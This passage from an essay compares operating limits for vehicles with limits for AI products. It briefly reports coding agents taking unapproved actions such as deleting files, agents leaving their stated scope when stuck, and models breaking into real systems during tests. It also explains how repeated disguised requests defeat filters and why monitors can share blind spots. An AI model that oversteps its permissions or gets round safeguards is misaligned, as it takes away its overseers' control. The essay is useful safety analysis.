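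Stating the limit in words does help when the task creates no pressure to break it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) covers harmless programming tasks in which agents took steps that nobody had approved. In one scenario, three of the four products deleted an old settings file. The study included about 7,500 runs in 500 scenarios, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that summarises it. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when researchers removed that statement.

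The survey takes this as a sign that the agent responds to the sentence and doesn't infer limits from the task, which seems likely. A written scope works, but somebody has to remember to write it, and the *ScopeBench* results suggest that the agent may not stay within it when stuck.

### A safe place to stop

Stopping is usually safer for a chatbot than for a vehicle. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a crash, and a drone that ends its flight falls on whatever is below, but a chatbot can usually decline to answer without endangering anyone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes work ask for clarification or abstain, since either is better than a confident error.

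The comparison between stopping a vehicle and stopping an AI agent holds best before the agent has acted. An agent that has sent an email can't take it back. In a hospital, a dosing tool that stops during treatment leaves the patient without a dose decision until a clinician takes over, so it needs something like the handover in Level 3 driving automation, to a trained person who has time to respond. If a request calls for dangerous information, the model has to stop before it answers, because the user keeps whatever it has already written.

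### Counting exposure

Road safety statistics divide crashes by miles driven. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count requests, the equivalent of miles, very accurately, so it has better exposure data than NHTSA had for Autopilot. Harmful outcomes are much harder to count than crashes. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, whereas a fraud or break-in that a model made easier may happen months later, with nothing to connect it to the conversation.

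Operating experience can't show that the rarest harms are rare enough. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is at least one in 10 million a year. By the zero-event formula, it would take 30 million years without such an event to show a rate below that from experience alone. Their sketch relies instead on evidence that the model can't cause the event. It allows for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training, after which the developer has to write a new case. That argument weakens as models improve, and a developer can no longer use it for cybersecurity once it has rated its own model "Critical".

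Researchers can count a system's hazardous actions when its task is narrow. Habli and colleagues describe a purpose-built system, not a frontier model, that recommends doses of a blood pressure drug for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose, defined as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure. In records of 2,160 cases, the clinicians had made such a change in 3%, and the system would have done so in 35%. After the researchers changed its training, the system's figure fell to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but the precise definition let the researchers measure the problem and reduce it before anyone used the system to treat patients.

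### Users who try to get past the limit

Some people deliberately search for weaknesses in an AI company's filters, whereas snow doesn't adapt to a car's snow detector. A low miss rate therefore offers less protection for AI than for vehicles. Suppose a filter misses one disguised request in 1,000 at random. A user who tries 1,000 different disguises has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and can then reuse and share the successful wording. If the next thousand users copy it, the filter may miss close to 100% of their requests.

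Khlaaf separates safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from people who attack it. Domain limits on road vehicles are mainly a safety measure, and copying them for frontier AI doesn't provide security. Some vehicle users are uncooperative, such as drivers who let Autopilot run without watching the road and drone pilots who ignore airspace rules. But most of them want convenience and would gain nothing from a crash, whereas a person who gets around an AI system's limits to obtain malware wants the very output the limits were meant to withhold.

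Vetted access is the best defense against hostile users because it keeps most of them out. Like a fenced track for airport shuttles, it has the drawback that most people can't use the service.

### Copies of the model

Waymo could narrow the operating limits on its whole fleet in a day because it owned every car. An AI developer has the same control over a model that runs only on its own servers. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, copies run without the developer's account checks, filters and monitoring.

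The refusals that a developer trains into a model remain in a copy, but they don't necessarily last. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out that companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify a model can compromise its safety features, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective. A stolen copy of a robotaxi's software, by contrast, would need a car with the right sensors, and the thief would have to drive it on public roads where the police could see it.

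If a model is copied, removing a dangerous ability during training should hold up better than any filter. This corresponds to removing the hazard, which ranks highest in the hierarchy of controls. Feakins and colleagues give altered training as an example of what a safety case should cover, though they think the amount of training data makes it impossible to remove all the relevant knowledge about weapons. Developers that can't remove the ability have to treat the security of the weights as part of the boundary, because an operating limit on a hosted model can be bypassed if the weights are stolen.

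### Harm that leaves the domain

Vehicles cause physical harm within a limited range. A car crash injures people within metres, and European drone rules require operators to consider an area reaching 5 to 35 km from the flight. Harm from a pathogen or a self-spreading computer program has no such limit, and it may reach people who have never used the AI model involved.

Habli and colleagues respond that the model does not cause this harm alone. A person without expertise who asks about a pathogen must also intend harm and have the materials to cause it. Limits on who uses a model can therefore reduce even catastrophic risks, by an amount that depends on how often a successful breach leads to catastrophe. If 10,000 people try to misuse a model and a limit stops 99% of them, 100 still get through.

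| Chance that one success leads to catastrophe | Risk without the limit | Risk with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | About 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

In the top row, the limit reduces the risk about as much as it reduces the breaches, just as excluding miles does for cars. In the bottom row, 100 people still get through, so the limit barely reduces the risk. Developers don't know which row better describes a given ability, and the answer probably changes as models improve.

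The point about human intent is also weaker when the model itself acts. The models that broke into real systems in the summer of 2026 were running in their developers' own tests, so no restriction on customers would have prevented the incidents. Unlike a car, which can do little damage while engineers are still writing its software, a frontier model can do some during training and testing, so the boundary has to be in place by then.

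Feakins and colleagues also note that if a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. They suggest that ALARP's test of gross disproportion eases this problem. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the test works only if the harm has a finite value. At the £2 million per death used earlier, a one in 10 million yearly chance of killing 8 billion people would justify spending £1.6 billion a year to remove it, or £16 billion with a disproportion factor of 10. Those sums leave out future generations, but a regulator could at least debate them.

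### Narrow and broad uses

The answers depend heavily on the product. The table compares the sepsis system with a coding agent confined to one codebase, a chat service open to everyone, and an agent connected to a person's email, files and payment accounts.

| | Sepsis dosing system | Agent in one codebase | Open chat | Agent with broad access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the boundary | Patients, drug, size of dose change | Files and commands | Forbidden topics | Accounts and types of action |
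| Noticing the edge | Checks on patient data | File permissions | Guesses about intent | Permissions for some actions, guesses for the rest |
| Stopping safely | A clinician takes over | Stop and restore the old version | Refuse | Pause, but some actions are final |
| Counting | Patients and dose changes | Tasks and unapproved changes | Requests, but few outcomes | Actions, but not all their effects |
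| Hostile users | Rare | Few, but text in the code may contain planted instructions | Some, and persistent | Some, plus planted instructions |
| Copies | Can do little else | Lose the outside limits | Lose the outside limits | Lose the outside limits |
| Reach of the harm | Mostly the patient | Small if cut off from live systems | Potentially worldwide | Potentially worldwide |

The cases in the first two columns are close to a robotaxi's, and in some respects easier. The agent in one codebase, for example, can undo most of its mistakes, which a car cannot do. In the last two columns, the "domain" is little more than a list of prohibitions.

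The same frontier model could run inside the last three products, and a hospital could use it too. Confining one product doesn't change what the model can do elsewhere, so Habli and colleagues keep the argument about the model separate from the argument about the system.

### What developers can borrow

Vehicle practice suggests a fairly definite routine for narrow AI products. The developer lists the tasks, users, tools and data for which it has evidence, and excludes everything else. It enforces these limits as far as possible by withholding tools and permissions, and relies on instructions to the model only for the rest. It tests near the boundary with disguised requests and with tasks that can't be finished inside the limits, since an agent that behaves well on easy tasks may not when it is stuck. It also specifies what happens outside the boundary and who takes over.

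Results from general tests of the model are still useful here. McDermid and colleagues suggest turning each known weakness into a question about the particular setting. For a car that moves from France to Germany, the general worry about unfamiliar conditions becomes a question about which road signs differ in meaning or size. For a hospital tool, it might become a question about patients younger than any in the training data.

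The monitor should also differ from the system it watches. McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, so one that supervises another may miss the same things. File permissions and spending caps don't have this weakness.

When a company replaces the model inside a product, it should test the limits again, even if the product's written scope hasn't changed. The *ScopeBench* results suggest that a newer, more capable model may be worse at staying within limits that its predecessor kept to.

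The comparison gives much less support to a general release. A company can't argue that a model is safe to publish because its intended uses are harmless, since people who download it choose their own uses. It also can't treat a year without a disaster like a million miles without a crash, because the model, its users and the known ways around its safeguards will all have changed. Restricting the first product to narrow uses is almost no help in deciding whether to train the next, more capable model, which the developer will have to contain in its own laboratory before it has any customers.
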